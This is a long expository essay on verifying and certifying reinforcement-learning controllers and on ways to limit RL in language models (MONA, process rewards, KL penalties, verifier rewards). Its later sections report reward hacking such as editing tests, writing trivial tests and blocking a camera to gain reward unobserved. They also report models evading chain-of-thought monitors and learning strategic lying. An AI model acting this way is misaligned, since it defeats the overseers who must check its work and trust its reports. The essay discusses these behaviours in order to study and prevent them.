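The best-known case of proving properties of a neural controller is ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) checked an early prototype, which chooses between five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

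The designers begin with a model of how two aircraft move and a cost for each outcome, mainly collisions and unnecessary alerts. They then compute a score for each action by dynamic programming, which works backwards from the end of an encounter. Leaving aside uncertainty about the other aircraft's position, the score is

$$Q(s,a)=c(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\min_{a'}Q(s',a'),$$

where $c$ is the immediate cost and $P(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from situation $s$ to $s'$. The best action has the lowest score.

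The designers supply the probabilities, so this avoids trial and error, but the result still minimises a cost. Suppose a collision costs 1, flying on carries a 5% risk of collision, and turning reduces that risk to 1%. If an alert costs 0.01, turning has an expected cost of 0.02 and flying on has an expected cost of 0.05, so the system advises a turn. If an alert costs 0.1 instead, the expected cost of turning rises to 0.11 and the system advises flying on. A badly chosen cost would therefore produce bad advice even if every later step worked.

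The full table of scores takes up more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. The developers therefore used supervised regression to train 45 small networks to reproduce it, one for each combination of the previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has five inputs, five outputs, and 300 hidden units in six layers, for a total of about 13,000 parameters. Together the networks take up less than 3 megabytes.

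Engineers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even with no failures, the rule of three would only bound the failure rate at about one in 500,000, and only for encounters like the simulated ones. Katz and colleagues instead wrote a solver, Reluplex, that searches for any input that breaks a requirement. Each hidden unit outputs either its input or zero, whichever is larger. If we fix which units output zero, the network becomes a set of linear equations, and the simplex method can determine whether any input breaks the requirement. But 300 units have $2^{300}$ combinations (about $2\times10^{90}$), too many to check individually. Reluplex therefore starts with a rough solution in which some units have the wrong output for their input, corrects them one at a time, and splits the problem into two cases only when a unit needs repeated correction. It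 often had to split on only about a tenth of the units.

Katz and colleagues checked ten requirements, including these:

| Situation and requirement | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out on 4 |
| Similar situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 |
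| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two requirements) | 42 for each | Proved for all |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | False |

The last requirement failed. The solver found an input for which the network's advice contradicted the table it had learned. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network. They decided that the 35 failures on the second requirement were acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so they may advise a turn even when the intruder is far away, which the requirement wrongly ruled out.

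These proofs cover one piece of advice at a time. They do not show that an aircraft following the advice will avoid a collision. Proving that would also require a model of how both aircraft move. Reluplex also used floating-point arithmetic, so rounding errors could in principle invalidate a proof.

The solver works from a network's weights, regardless of how they were learned. Katz and colleagues could have checked these requirements just as well on networks of the same size and structure trained by reinforcement learning. The ACAS Xu approach adds the table, an independent record of what the network should do in each situation.

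### What network verifiers can handle now

Verifiers have become much faster since 2017, when some of these checks took days. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest between 13 tools. They had up to 116 seconds for each of 186 ACAS Xu problems, which made up one of the easier parts of the contest. The winner, α,β-CROWN, proved 1,982 properties in the main track and found counterexamples to another 1,182. The previous year's contest, described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), had eight teams.

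The best tools calculate bounds before they split the problem into cases. If a unit's input $z$ lies between −1 and 3, its output lies between 0 and $0.75(z+1)$. The tools pass such bounds through the network layer by layer. If the worst output the bounds allow meets the requirement, the proof is complete. Otherwise the tools treat $z<0$ and $z\ge0$ as separate cases, which gives tighter bounds in each.

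A network's size is a poor guide to what a tool can prove about it. The largest network in the 2026 competition had 138 million parameters, but the tools were asked only about small changes to particular images, sometimes to a single pixel. One benchmark tested two transformers, the type of network behind large language models, but its proposers deliberately kept them small, with two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. These transformers classified images with about 60% accuracy, and the tools had to prove that changing each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range would not alter the answer.

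Verification tools can fail even on networks trained specifically to be easy to verify. One set of competition problems came from six such image classifiers. The set's proposer gave the verifier α,β-CROWN 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 questions about these networks. It failed to settle 2,994 of them, or 5%, and the failure rate for the worst network was 14%.

The competition also included a language benchmark. A language model turns a sentence into a list of numbers, and a classifier with about 4,000 parameters then detects, for example, whether a user is asking a chatbot if it is human. The verifier checks whether the classifier gives the same answer for every list of numbers in a box around those for the sentence and its paraphrases. A proof therefore covers the classifier but not the language model.

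Verifiers are more useful for small controllers. One set of nine control problems has two to six state variables per problem. Each problem combines the controller, the equations of motion and a safety certificate into one network with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. The certificate is a function that marks states as safe. The verifier must prove that every marked state respects the limits and leads only to other marked states. Unlike the ACAS Xu requirements, this proof covers everything the controller does from a marked state onward, but only if the system follows the stated equations.

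Verifiers can be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. An unfinished prototype did so 955 times, the fourth-place tool 94 times, and the winner once. Ladner and colleagues hope that later competitions will require tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

### Turning a learned policy into a decision tree

Another approach is to replace the network with something easier to verify, such as a decision tree. A tree chooses an action through a series of simple tests, like whether a ball is to the left of a certain point. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, which trains a tree to imitate a network already trained with RL.

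VIPER follows DAgger's procedure, with the network as the expert and a tree as the learner. The difference is that VIPER repeats examples in proportion to

$$\tilde\ell(s)=V^*(s)-\min_a Q^*(s,a),$$

the gap between the reward that the network expects in situation $s$ and the reward it expects after the worst possible action. If a wrong turn costs 100 at a cliff edge and 0.1 on an open road, the tree sees the cliff edge 1,000 times as often as an equally common stretch of road. It can then spend its few questions where they matter. The resulting trees were about a tenth as large as DAgger's, with fewer than 1,000 nodes, and earned perfect scores on three simple control tasks.

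In one of these tasks, a paddle keeps a ball from reaching the bottom of the screen. Bastani and colleagues wanted to prove that the tree never loses. Given the height of the screen and the ball's minimum speed, a ball that starts in the upper half should return there within 40 steps. If it always does, the paddle never misses, because the same argument applies after each return. The tree and the game are both piecewise linear, so a standard solver can check every starting position at once. The solver found a position from which the tree loses, although the tree had a perfect score in play. With a slightly longer paddle, the proof succeeded.

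This is a strong reply to the view that reward training prevents verification, because a reward-trained network supplied the behaviour and the tree that replaced it had a proof covering every starting position. The reply applies only where a small tree can perform the task. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) notes that VIPER's trees perform poorly when a tree cannot approximate the original network well. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that VIPER only handles tasks with a fixed list of actions, and that people cannot follow the deeper trees by hand, though a computer can check them. According to *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023), smaller trees can sometimes perform as well.

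The proofs in VIPER also depend on simplifications. For a pole balanced on a moving cart, the safety check covers only ten time steps and uses linear equations in place of the real ones. For the Atari game Pong, Bastani and colleagues had no equations, so they could check only whether small changes to the input altered the tree's action. The tree received the positions of the ball and paddles as input. A system that had to find them in camera images would need another component, which the proof does not cover.

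### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes a way to extend this kind of assurance to much more capable systems. In its approach, a world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces an auditable certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The certificate may be a proof that covers every input or an upper limit on the probability of harm. The approach does not restrict how developers train the system, so the system could include a policy learned from reward.

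They argue that testing alone cannot support high confidence. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before releasing it, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day. A powerful system may also change the world it operates in, so that conditions no longer resemble those it was tested in.

The most common objection is that a proof about a model holds in reality only if the model is accurate. No one has an accurate model of a hospital or an economy, and a model could omit whatever causes the harm. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that the guarantee is relative to the model. They require the model to cover every effect that bears on the specification and, where feasible, to include more possible outcomes than could really occur. They would also use several models when nobody knows which is right. For example, three models with a 90%, 9% and 1% probability of being right might give the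 chance of harm as one in a million, one in 100,000 and one in 1,000, respectively. The weighted average is about 12 in a million. If nobody can justify those probabilities, the cautious estimate is the highest of the three, one in 1,000.

Such caution limits what a system can do. A driving system that allows for every conceivable action by every pedestrian might never move. A less cautious model lets the system do more but weakens the guarantees, and mathematics cannot determine the right balance between the two.

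In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann adds a defence in case the model is wrong. A monitor checks whether the system's observations fit the model, and if they don't, a simpler backup controller can take over, much like the shields that engineers put around reward-trained controllers. This would help the car on ice only if its wheels slipped early enough for the backup to stop it before it crashed.

In my car and pedestrian cases, harm is at least easy to define.

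For more general systems, the specification might forbid any action that causes a person harm, but Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that neither "harm" nor "cause" is easy to formalise.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple started at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), was to be the largest test of these ideas. Its original aim was to show that advanced AI could run systems such as power grids under mathematical guarantees. Its organisers hoped this would build consensus for deploying powerful AI only behind a verified "gatekeeper".

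The programme has since changed course. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that he had cancelled the plan to develop specialised AI systems because he expected ordinary frontier models to acquire most of the necessary abilities soon. Ammann, his successor as director, reports that the £18 million for that work went to tools for writing and checking proofs. She also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme now concentrates on cybersecurity. It has dropped a planned funding round for physical systems and is spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help prove software and hardware secure. The programme ends in 2027, so it may not produce the large demonstration on physical infrastructure that was first promised.

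The new plan relies on frontier models, which developers train partly by RL, to write the proofs. Nobody has to trust those models, because a small, separate program checks each proof. Dalrymple also suggests that AI companies could use the checker's result as a training signal, since it would be much harder to exploit than ordinary tests. A function that only looks up three stored Fibonacci values can pass tests of those three values, but no valid proof will show that it is correct for every input. A model could still exploit a gap in the specification. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a valid proof can show that a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it.

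## What aviation regulators and assurance standards accept

Engineers can rarely prove that a whole aircraft system is safe, so aviation regulators also rely on evidence about how its makers developed it. The rules for that evidence assume that people wrote the software line by line. Regulators and manufacturers are now extending these rules to machine learning, starting with supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples labelled with the right answer. They have left reinforcement learning for later.

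### Three billion flight hours

By convention, a failure that would be catastrophic for an airliner must have a probability below about $10^{-9}$ per flight hour. By the rule of three, showing this by testing alone takes

$$n \;\approx\; \frac{3}{10^{-9}} \;=\; 3\times10^{9}\ \text{hours}$$

without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying day and night would need about 342 years. A thousand simulators running at 100 times real speed would need about three and a half years, but the result would hold only for the conditions they simulate.

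An independent backup reduces the amount of testing needed. If a monitor catches all but one in 10,000 of a network's dangerous errors, the network can be allowed one such error every 100,000 hours, which takes about 300,000 hours of testing to show. To show that the monitor is that reliable, it must catch about 30,000 dangerous errors in a row. Multiplying the two rates is valid only if the monitor is no more likely to miss the network's errors than the errors in its test.

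Because testing can't reach the target, regulators also require development assurance. The Air Current, an aviation news publication, defines this as processes that give confidence that a system does its job without unacceptable unintended behaviour. Development assurance levels run from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for those with no effect on safety. Higher levels require more rigorous work but do not assign the software a failure rate.

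### EASA's concept papers

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) publishes non-binding concept papers to tell manufacturers what evidence it expects to ask for. Issue 01 appeared in December 2021 and covered systems that assist a person who makes every decision. In a draft that Aviation Today (2021) quoted, EASA proposed to shift assurance towards the correctness, completeness and representativeness of the training, validation and verification data. It called this approach learning assurance.

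EASA followed with Issue 02 in March 2024. It expanded the guidance on supervised learning and added a first set of objectives for unsupervised learning, which looks for structure in unlabelled data, but left reinforcement learning for the next update. It also extended the guidance to systems that choose and carry out actions while a person keeps full oversight. Most of its examples are perception or prediction tasks, such as finding damage in X-ray images or estimating how fast an aircraft will climb, though they include an automatic taxiing system developed with Boeing.

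Even for supervised learning, EASA will initially accept no learned component at level A or B, because it has little operational experience with its guidance and nobody has yet settled how a manufacturer could show compliance with some of the hardest objectives. For unsupervised learning, it accepts only level D, partly because methods for bounding how much worse a model performs on new data are less mature.

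On 3 June 2026, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03, which adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI (systems that reason from explicit logic and stored knowledge). It also covers advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the paper's opening chapters, explains that EASA wants evidence about the data, scenarios or knowledge base behind a system. According to the post, EASA accepts a precise description of the system's intended operating conditions as a proxy for tracing each behaviour to a requirement.

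For an RL controller, the simulator supplies most of the scenarios, so an engineer can assess whether they are correct, complete and representative. Even if they are, the reward could still be wrong, for example by favouring a quick arrival over a safe one. The policy also may not have practised the difficult scenarios often enough, which depends on how it explored.

The consultation on Issue 03 closed on 12 August 2026. In a September paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) still called it a proposed issue and described it as a step towards future rules. EASA has already begun formal rulemaking, proposing detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025 in response to the EU's AI Act. Comments closed in March 2026, and *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that EASA had yet to respond.

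### The joint industry standard

Manufacturers usually show that they meet aviation rules by following an industry standard that the regulator accepts. For machine learning, that standard would be ARP6983 / ED-324, which a joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, two aerospace standards bodies, has been preparing since 2019. The first version covers only models that learn offline by supervised learning and then stay frozen, at level C or below, according to the committee's presentation to a US Federal Aviation Administration meeting (SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025).

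"Offline" here means that all learning ends before the system enters service, whereas in offline RL it means that the training data are fixed. A developer can freeze an RL policy as easily as an image classifier, and each is then a fixed function from inputs to outputs. The requirement to freeze the model is therefore compatible with RL, but the restriction to supervised learning excludes it.

| Method | EASA Issue 02 | ARP6983 / ED-324, first version (draft) |
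|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | Levels C and below | Levels C and below, frozen models only |
| Unsupervised learning | Level D | Outside the scope |
| Reinforcement learning | Left for Issue 03 | Left for the second version |
| Symbolic AI | Left for Issue 03 | Outside the scope |

Air traffic management has its own software levels, and the limits there are different. The draft standard covers software up to the second-highest level, but Issue 02 excludes that level.

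The limit at level C also makes testing more useful. Level C normally applies to failures that would be serious but neither hazardous nor catastrophic. The conventional target for such failures is $10^{-5}$ per flight hour. Showing that a system meets this target takes about 300,000 hours without a failure, or 12.5 days on a thousand simulators running at normal speed.

The standard is late. EUROCAE's committee page previously gave a target date of 31 December 2025. The first SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and by August 2025 the target was June 2026. The current page, *WG-114*, lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026.

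The committee says the restriction limits risk, but the risks it names are learning in service, complicated integration with other systems, and novelty in general. It plans to cover RL in the second version, and EUROCAE lists a separate report on RL and the gaps in the standard, due in June 2027. The exclusion is therefore a decision about scope, and neither EASA nor the committee has found that RL is unsafe. Still, a manufacturer that wants to certify an RL controller before then would probably have to agree with the regulator on the evidence for that project.

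### Why labelled data suits the process

*What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, in Military & Aerospace Electronics, explains that certification normally requires developers to trace each software function to a documented requirement and test that the software meets it. An engineer can point to the lines of code that implement a rule about landing gear, but no one can do this with a neural network's weights, whether the network learned from labels or from reward. The committee calls this a gap in the current approach because a machine produces the low-level design, which does not trace directly to functional needs.

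Supervised learning lets engineers trace the data instead. Suppose a network must find the runway in camera images taken in four kinds of weather, three kinds of light and five ranges of distance, which make 60 combinations. An auditor can count the images in each, find that only 40 of 60,000 show distant runways in snow at dusk, and ask for more. A second person can check the labels, and the developers can set aside images for a final test. The dataset stays the same throughout, so everyone can inspect the same evidence.

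An RL policy generates its own training data, and the data change as it learns. For example, a taxiing controller might reach an icy junction in one out of ten episodes early in training, slide, and learn to take another route. If it later reaches the junction once in 10,000 episodes, its last 100,000 episodes include the junction only ten times, and it may handle the junction badly when a closure leaves no other route. An auditor could inspect a complete training log, but changing the reward would produce a different log. The log also contains scores rather than right answers, so checking it requires checking the reward, the simulator and the exploration method that produced it.

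An RL controller needs different evidence for these reasons, but they do not show that good evidence is impossible. A simulator can start thousands of episodes at the icy junction, whereas collecting thousands of photographs of it would be difficult. A well-audited dataset is also less reassuring for a network that controls a vehicle than for one that labels images, because a cloned controller can steer into situations that nobody recorded.

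The draft's restriction on training method seems to allow the ACAS Xu networks, and even a network trained to imitate a finished RL policy. An auditor would therefore have to check both where the labels came from and whether the network reproduces them.

### An assurance case for a reward-trained vehicle

Researchers at the University of York have worked out what an assurance case for RL could contain. Their earlier method, AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems), guides developers of supervised learning components through six stages, each producing evidence and part of the safety argument. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts this method to RL as AMLAS-RL and applies it to a simulated two-wheeled delivery vehicle. The vehicle must reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle and spending little time in eight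 zones that could damage its cargo.

The first stage sets the safety requirements. The vehicle must reach the goal before its energy runs out in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and collide in at most 10% of missions. The second stage translates these into requirements for the learned component, which are the same because the RL policy controls the whole vehicle. The team notes that the limits on unsafe zones and collisions may conflict with reaching the goal.

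The main change is in the third stage. AMLAS requires datasets to be relevant, accurate, balanced and complete, and AMLAS-RL applies the same criteria to whatever generates the policy's experience. A simulator must reproduce real dynamics, cover the operating environment and supply inputs like those of the deployed system. The training plan must make the policy explore widely and revisit situations where appropriate. Instead of datasets, the stage produces a training plan, a plan for the developers' own tests, and a verification plan. An independent team writes the verification plan and keeps it from the developers so that they can't tune the policy to pass the final tests.

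In the fourth stage, the developers choose the reward and train the policy. At each step the vehicle earns reward in proportion to how much closer it gets to the goal, and loses 0.1 for being in an unsafe zone or 10 for a collision. Over a mission, the progress terms cancel except for the first and last distances. Ignoring the discount on later rewards, the total is

$$\beta\,(D_{\text{start}}-D_{\text{end}})\;-\;0.1\,n_{\text{unsafe}}\;-\;10\,n_{\text{collision}},$$

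where $D$ is the distance to the goal, $\beta$ a scaling factor, and the two $n$ terms count steps in unsafe zones and collisions. The energy limit does not appear, and nothing special happens at the 20th step in an unsafe zone. A hundred such steps cost as much as a collision. A policy with a high reward could therefore still break the requirements, which is why AMLAS-RL tests the requirements separately.

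Mistakes enter these formulas easily, and the paper itself contains two. Its printed reward subtracts costs that are already negative, which would turn both penalties into bonuses. The printed verification queries swap the labels for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle, so they would require a collision in at least 60% of missions. The results suggest that the software used the intended formulas.

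In the fifth stage, the independent team runs 500 missions from random positions and 250 that start close to the obstacle. It also builds a simplified probabilistic model of the vehicle from 5,000 further runs and analyses it with a program called PRISM. The results, with those of the developers' own tests, were:

| Test | Reached goal | Average steps in unsafe zones | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
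| Requirement | At least 60% | At most 20 per mission | At most 10% |
| Developers' test, 1,000 missions | 60.2% | 15.94 | 7.56% |
| Random starts, 500 missions | 60.8% | 15.51 | 5.4% |
| Starts near the obstacle, 250 missions | 57.6% | 23.48 | 7.6% |
| Probabilistic model, from 5,000 runs | 60.4% | 17.52 | 5.8% |

The vehicle fails two requirements when it starts near the obstacle, a problem the developers' own test had not revealed. Imrie and colleagues therefore recommend returning to the third stage. The process stopped an inadequate policy before deployment.

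### What the vehicle's tests leave unproved

The other results don't firmly show that the vehicle meets its requirements, although Imrie and colleagues treat them as if they do. With 1,000 missions, the 95% margin of error on the success rate is about three percentage points. A vehicle with a true success rate of 59% would score at least 60.2% in almost a quarter of such tests. If the observed rate stayed at 60.4%, it would take about 40,000 missions to show with 95% confidence that the true rate exceeds 60%. Similarly, a success rate of 57.6% in 250 missions does not establish that the true rate near the obstacle is below 60%.

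The stated requirement limits the time spent in unsafe zones on each mission, so averages across missions do not test it. An average of 15.5 steps could come from a vehicle that spends no steps in unsafe zones on half its missions and 31 on the other half. The collision results are stronger because every test from random positions puts the rate clearly below 10%, though the margin of error for starts near the obstacle extends slightly above 10%.

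The probabilistic model provides less assurance than a proof of the controller would. It describes the vehicle only by its progress, its remaining energy and its distances from the obstacle and the unsafe zones. If these values match, the model doesn't distinguish a vehicle heading straight for the obstacle from one driving away from it. PRISM computes exact results for the model, but the transition probabilities are estimates from the same simulator.

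Imrie and colleagues assume that this simulator captures the vehicle perfectly, which is true in their example because the vehicle exists only in simulation. They describe the sixth stage but do not carry it out. In that stage, developers would put the policy into the complete system and log its errors. Developers might add a shield that overrides dangerous actions, or look for unintended habits such as always driving in reverse. Imrie and colleagues plan to repeat the exercise with a physical robot. They leave open how to treat the reward in the argument. Developers choose the reward in the fourth stage, but it affects which situations the policy explores, and therefore the data requirements of the third stage.

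An earlier safety case covered an RL component on a physical vehicle, the Quanser QCar. According to Imrie and colleagues, its developers applied only three of the AMLAS stages, and did so after they had built the component. Neither example comes close to meeting aviation's requirements. If a delivery mission lasted an hour, a 10% chance of collision would be 100 million times the target for catastrophic failures.

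## The case for keeping reinforcement learning and limiting it

The York researchers kept reinforcement learning (RL) and looked for better ways to check what it produced. Many people who worry about advanced AI want the same for language models. They accept that reward can teach a system to cheat, but argue that a rule against RL would miss other risky kinds of training and might push developers towards larger and less transparent models. They would rather restrict what RL rewards and what the trained system can do.

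### How freely training can search

porby, a pseudonymous writer on AI safety, argues that the risk comes from how much freedom training has to find its own solution, and that the label "RL" is a poor guide to this. Imagine a simulated two-legged robot that has to climb a mountain 15 kilometres to the east. Its designers could reward it only at the summit, or at every step, correcting each slightly misplaced toe. Both are RL. The detailed reward leaves few ways to succeed except walking, whereas a robot rewarded only at the summit might exploit a bug in the physics simulation and launch itself across the map.

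Rewarding a learner only for reaching a distant goal rarely works in practice, because a learner that never reaches the goal gets no signal. If success took 20 correct choices, each between two options, random attempts would succeed about once in a million tries. With 100 choices, it would be about once in $10^{30}$. RL systems that solve hard problems therefore get guidance from another source, such as a pretrained model, a world model or the rules of a game. porby concludes that practical RL is much closer to supervised learning than to an unrestricted search, and that its extra unpredictability usually doesn't justify a ban.

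Steven Byrnes disagreed. He thinks an algorithm can have enough structure to learn and still have enough freedom to surprise its designers. His examples are MuZero, a DeepMind system that learned chess with its own world model, and human civilisation, since nobody could have predicted nuclear weapons from the architecture of the brain.

porby accepted that MuZero's strategies are unpredictable, but replied that its designers can still know the scope of its search. A system that learns only about board positions will not come to fake its commitment to winning at chess. This is convincing for a board game. A coding agent with a terminal and a network connection can search through whatever software it can reach, and its designers don't have a complete list of what that software makes possible.

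porby also made a concession to the other side. If someone found a way to reach the same result with no RL at all, they would probably have understood the problem better, and the system would often be safer for it.

### The same usefulness from a less capable model

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues that avoiding RL could increase the risk it was supposed to reduce. He thinks much of the danger grows with the underlying model's capability, and a developer who gave up RL would need a more capable model to do the same work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that RL lets a model apply 80% of its ability to a user's work, while prompting alone lets it apply 40%. Without RL, the developer would need a model with twice the ability.

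The argument is weaker if ability is harmless without goals. LawZero intends the Scientist AI to be both very capable and safe, because it would have no preference about outcomes. Greenblatt would have to reply that users want long tasks done. He thinks a system that does them probably has to be a competent agent with some awareness of its own abilities, so some process has to teach it those skills. Software that turned a predictor's answers into actions would also have to supply those skills.

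Brandes would reject Greenblatt's comparison because he prefers less useful systems to dangerously capable ones. Greenblatt's comparison is the relevant one if developers will build equally useful systems either way, but Brandes's would be if governments could hold everyone to less useful systems.

Greenblatt would cut back on two uses of RL. One teaches a system clever strategies that people don't understand or would never have thought of. The other rewards results with a scorer that the system exploits in a non-trivial fraction of attempts. He worries less about RL in which a person reads everything the system did and rates how good it seems, without rewarding the outcome. Even that could teach some flattery, or teach the system when a lie will raise its rating.

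He expects companies to do too much of the risky training. They might also do too little of the safer training, because it needs a great deal of skilled human labour and training a bigger model is easier. His rule would be difficult to apply because a developer can count only the exploits that someone detects. A low count might mean that the model rarely cheats or that it cheats without being caught.

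### Readable reasoning from a weaker model

Several people who replied to Brandes in *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* preferred a weak text generator that reasons at length over a strong one that needs no written reasoning. A language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many dependent steps it can perform before it has to write something down. If each of 60 layers could perform one step, a calculation with 1,000 dependent steps would need at least 17 tokens. A smaller model that reaches the same level of ability through longer reasoning therefore has to write down more of its intermediate results.

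But text only helps a supervisor who can understand it. The commenters pointed out that some training methods push models towards private jargon, and that others deliberately shorten the reasoning by moving it into the network's hidden activity. One proposal they favoured uses one model to reason and another to write the reply. Training can then make the reply polite or persuasive without teaching the reasoning model to hide anything.

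Another commenter thought that Brandes's worries did not fully apply to RL that rewards correct answers, because a model trained this way learns to solve problems and is not rewarded for changing anything in the world. Brandes agreed that rewarding real-world results is far more dangerous than rewarding mathematics, but he expected rewards for real-world results to become common. He also thought that hard mathematics and coding problems could teach strategic thinking by themselves.

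The preference for readable reasoning depends on RL leaving that reasoning readable. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra evaded chain-of-thought monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests. The commentator thezvi quotes this finding in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* and expects this monitoring to lose most of its value where it matters. He grants that monitors can still catch particular sabotage attempts when they see both the reasoning and the actions.

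### Rewarding steps instead of results

Process-based reward limits RL by scoring each step on whether it looks sound. In the earlier example, a model must add the primes below 20. If it counts 1 and 9 as primes but omits 3 and 7, its errors cancel and it answers 77, the correct total. An outcome-based checker gives it full marks, so training reinforces all four mistakes, whereas a judge who reads the list would penalize them.

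A judge who never sees the final result cannot reward a step for a consequence that nobody foresaw. However, training still reinforces steps that the judge overrates. If the judge is a network, the system can exploit its errors just as it can exploit a reward model's. People also make errors, and having them read every step of a long task is expensive.

Another drawback of scoring the chain of thought is that a model that loses reward for writing "I could edit the tests" may learn to edit them without writing it. A developer can avoid this by scoring the steps in the submitted work, such as the lines of a proof or the commands an agent runs, but not the private reasoning. The supervisor then has to rely on monitoring for whatever appears only in the reasoning.

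MONA, short for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, applies a similar idea to tasks with several actions. Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed it in 2025. Ordinary RL gives the action at step $t$ credit for everything that follows,

$$\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{\,k-t}\,r_k,$$

where $r_k$ is the reward at step $k$ and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. MONA gives it credit for

$$r_t + A(s_t,a_t),$$

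where $A$ is an overseer's judgement of how good action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$ will prove to be. The system optimises one step at a time, and the overseer does the looking ahead.

Suppose a model first writes tests for a program and then writes the program, which passes 60% of strict tests and all trivial ones. Ordinary RL gives trivial tests 0.4 more credit, so the model learns to write them. Under MONA, an overseer might give strict tests an approval of 0.9 and trivial ones 0.2, and the program's later success doesn't affect how the model learns to write tests. When the DeepMind researchers tried a task like this with a language model, MONA prevented the exploit that the model learned under ordinary RL. MONA also worked in a small grid world where an agent could block a camera to collect extra reward unobserved, a miniature version of the tampering Cohen worries about.

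MONA does not prevent exploits that take a single step. The model could still edit the tests while writing the program, if that raised its immediate reward. Designers also have to decide how much work counts as a step, since a week-long step allows a week of planning. Overseers have to approve actions based on how they expect them to turn out. If they wait to see the results before approving, they restore the long-term incentive.

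MONA also gives up good actions that the overseer fails to appreciate. A chess system trained with it might play about as well as its overseer can judge moves, and would miss many of MuZero's discoveries. Greenblatt would accept much of this loss because he wants training to avoid strategies that nobody understands. He thinks people could get almost everything they want done without such strategies, although wildly superhuman systems would eventually need them.

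### Pricing the distance from the starting model

A KL penalty limits the search more directly, by charging the policy for moving away from a reference model. Under the formula given earlier, a behaviour that started with probability $p$ and earns $\Delta$ more reward than everything else takes over half of all outputs when

$$\Delta \;=\; \beta\,\ln\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

For a behaviour that began with a probability of one in a million, the logarithm is about 13.8. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a designer can keep every such behaviour below 1% by setting $\beta$ to 0.11. But at that setting, a behaviour that began at one in a thousand can rise to about 90%.

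The penalty also limits good behaviour as much as bad. If the original model would find a correct proof once in a million attempts, the trained model would still find it in less than 1% of attempts. Developers who use RL to make models better at hard problems want such rare successes to become common, so they have a reason to weaken or drop the penalty.

Even a strong penalty works only if the reference model gives harmful behaviour a very low probability. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues argued in 2024 that a model imitating a person may not assign such a low probability in unfamiliar situations. In the earlier example, the total penalty for switching to pursuing reward was at most about 14, however long the agent continued. With $\beta = 0.11$, that subtracts about 1.5 units from the agent's reward. If misbehaving gained it 0.01 units per step, it would make up for the penalty in about 150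 steps.

KL penalties are therefore better suited to short tasks that resemble the reference model's training than to long tasks in new conditions. Unlike MONA, they also leave the system with an incentive to plan ahead.

### A formal verifier as the source of reward

Developers can also make the scorer harder to fool. *SLoSa* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) used a formal verifier to reward small language models that plan tasks for robots. The model receives a goal and a safety rule, such as tightening one nut before another, and writes a list of actions. The verifier checks whether it can read the list, whether each action is possible when the robot reaches it, and whether the plan obeys the rule and reaches the goal. It stops at the first failure.

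A plan that passes every check earns 1, and one that the verifier cannot read earns −1. Other failures earn a reward within a fixed range:

- Impossible action: −0.9 to −0.7
- Broken safety rule: −0.6 to −0.4
- Safe plan that misses the goal: −0.3 to −0.1

The position within a range depends on progress, which a classical planner calculates from $d_{\text{init}}$ and $d_{\text{res}}$, the lengths of the shortest routes to the goal from the start and from where the plan failed:

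$$\phi \;=\; \frac{d_{\text{init}}-d_{\text{res}}}{d_{\text{init}}+d_{\text{res}}}.$$

The full formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Suppose the goal is ten actions away. A plan that breaks the rule two actions before the goal has $\phi = 0.67$ and earns about −0.43. A safe plan that ends as far from the goal as it began has $\phi = 0$ and earns −0.2. The reward ranges for safe and rule-breaking plans don't overlap, so no amount of progress can make up for breaking the rule.

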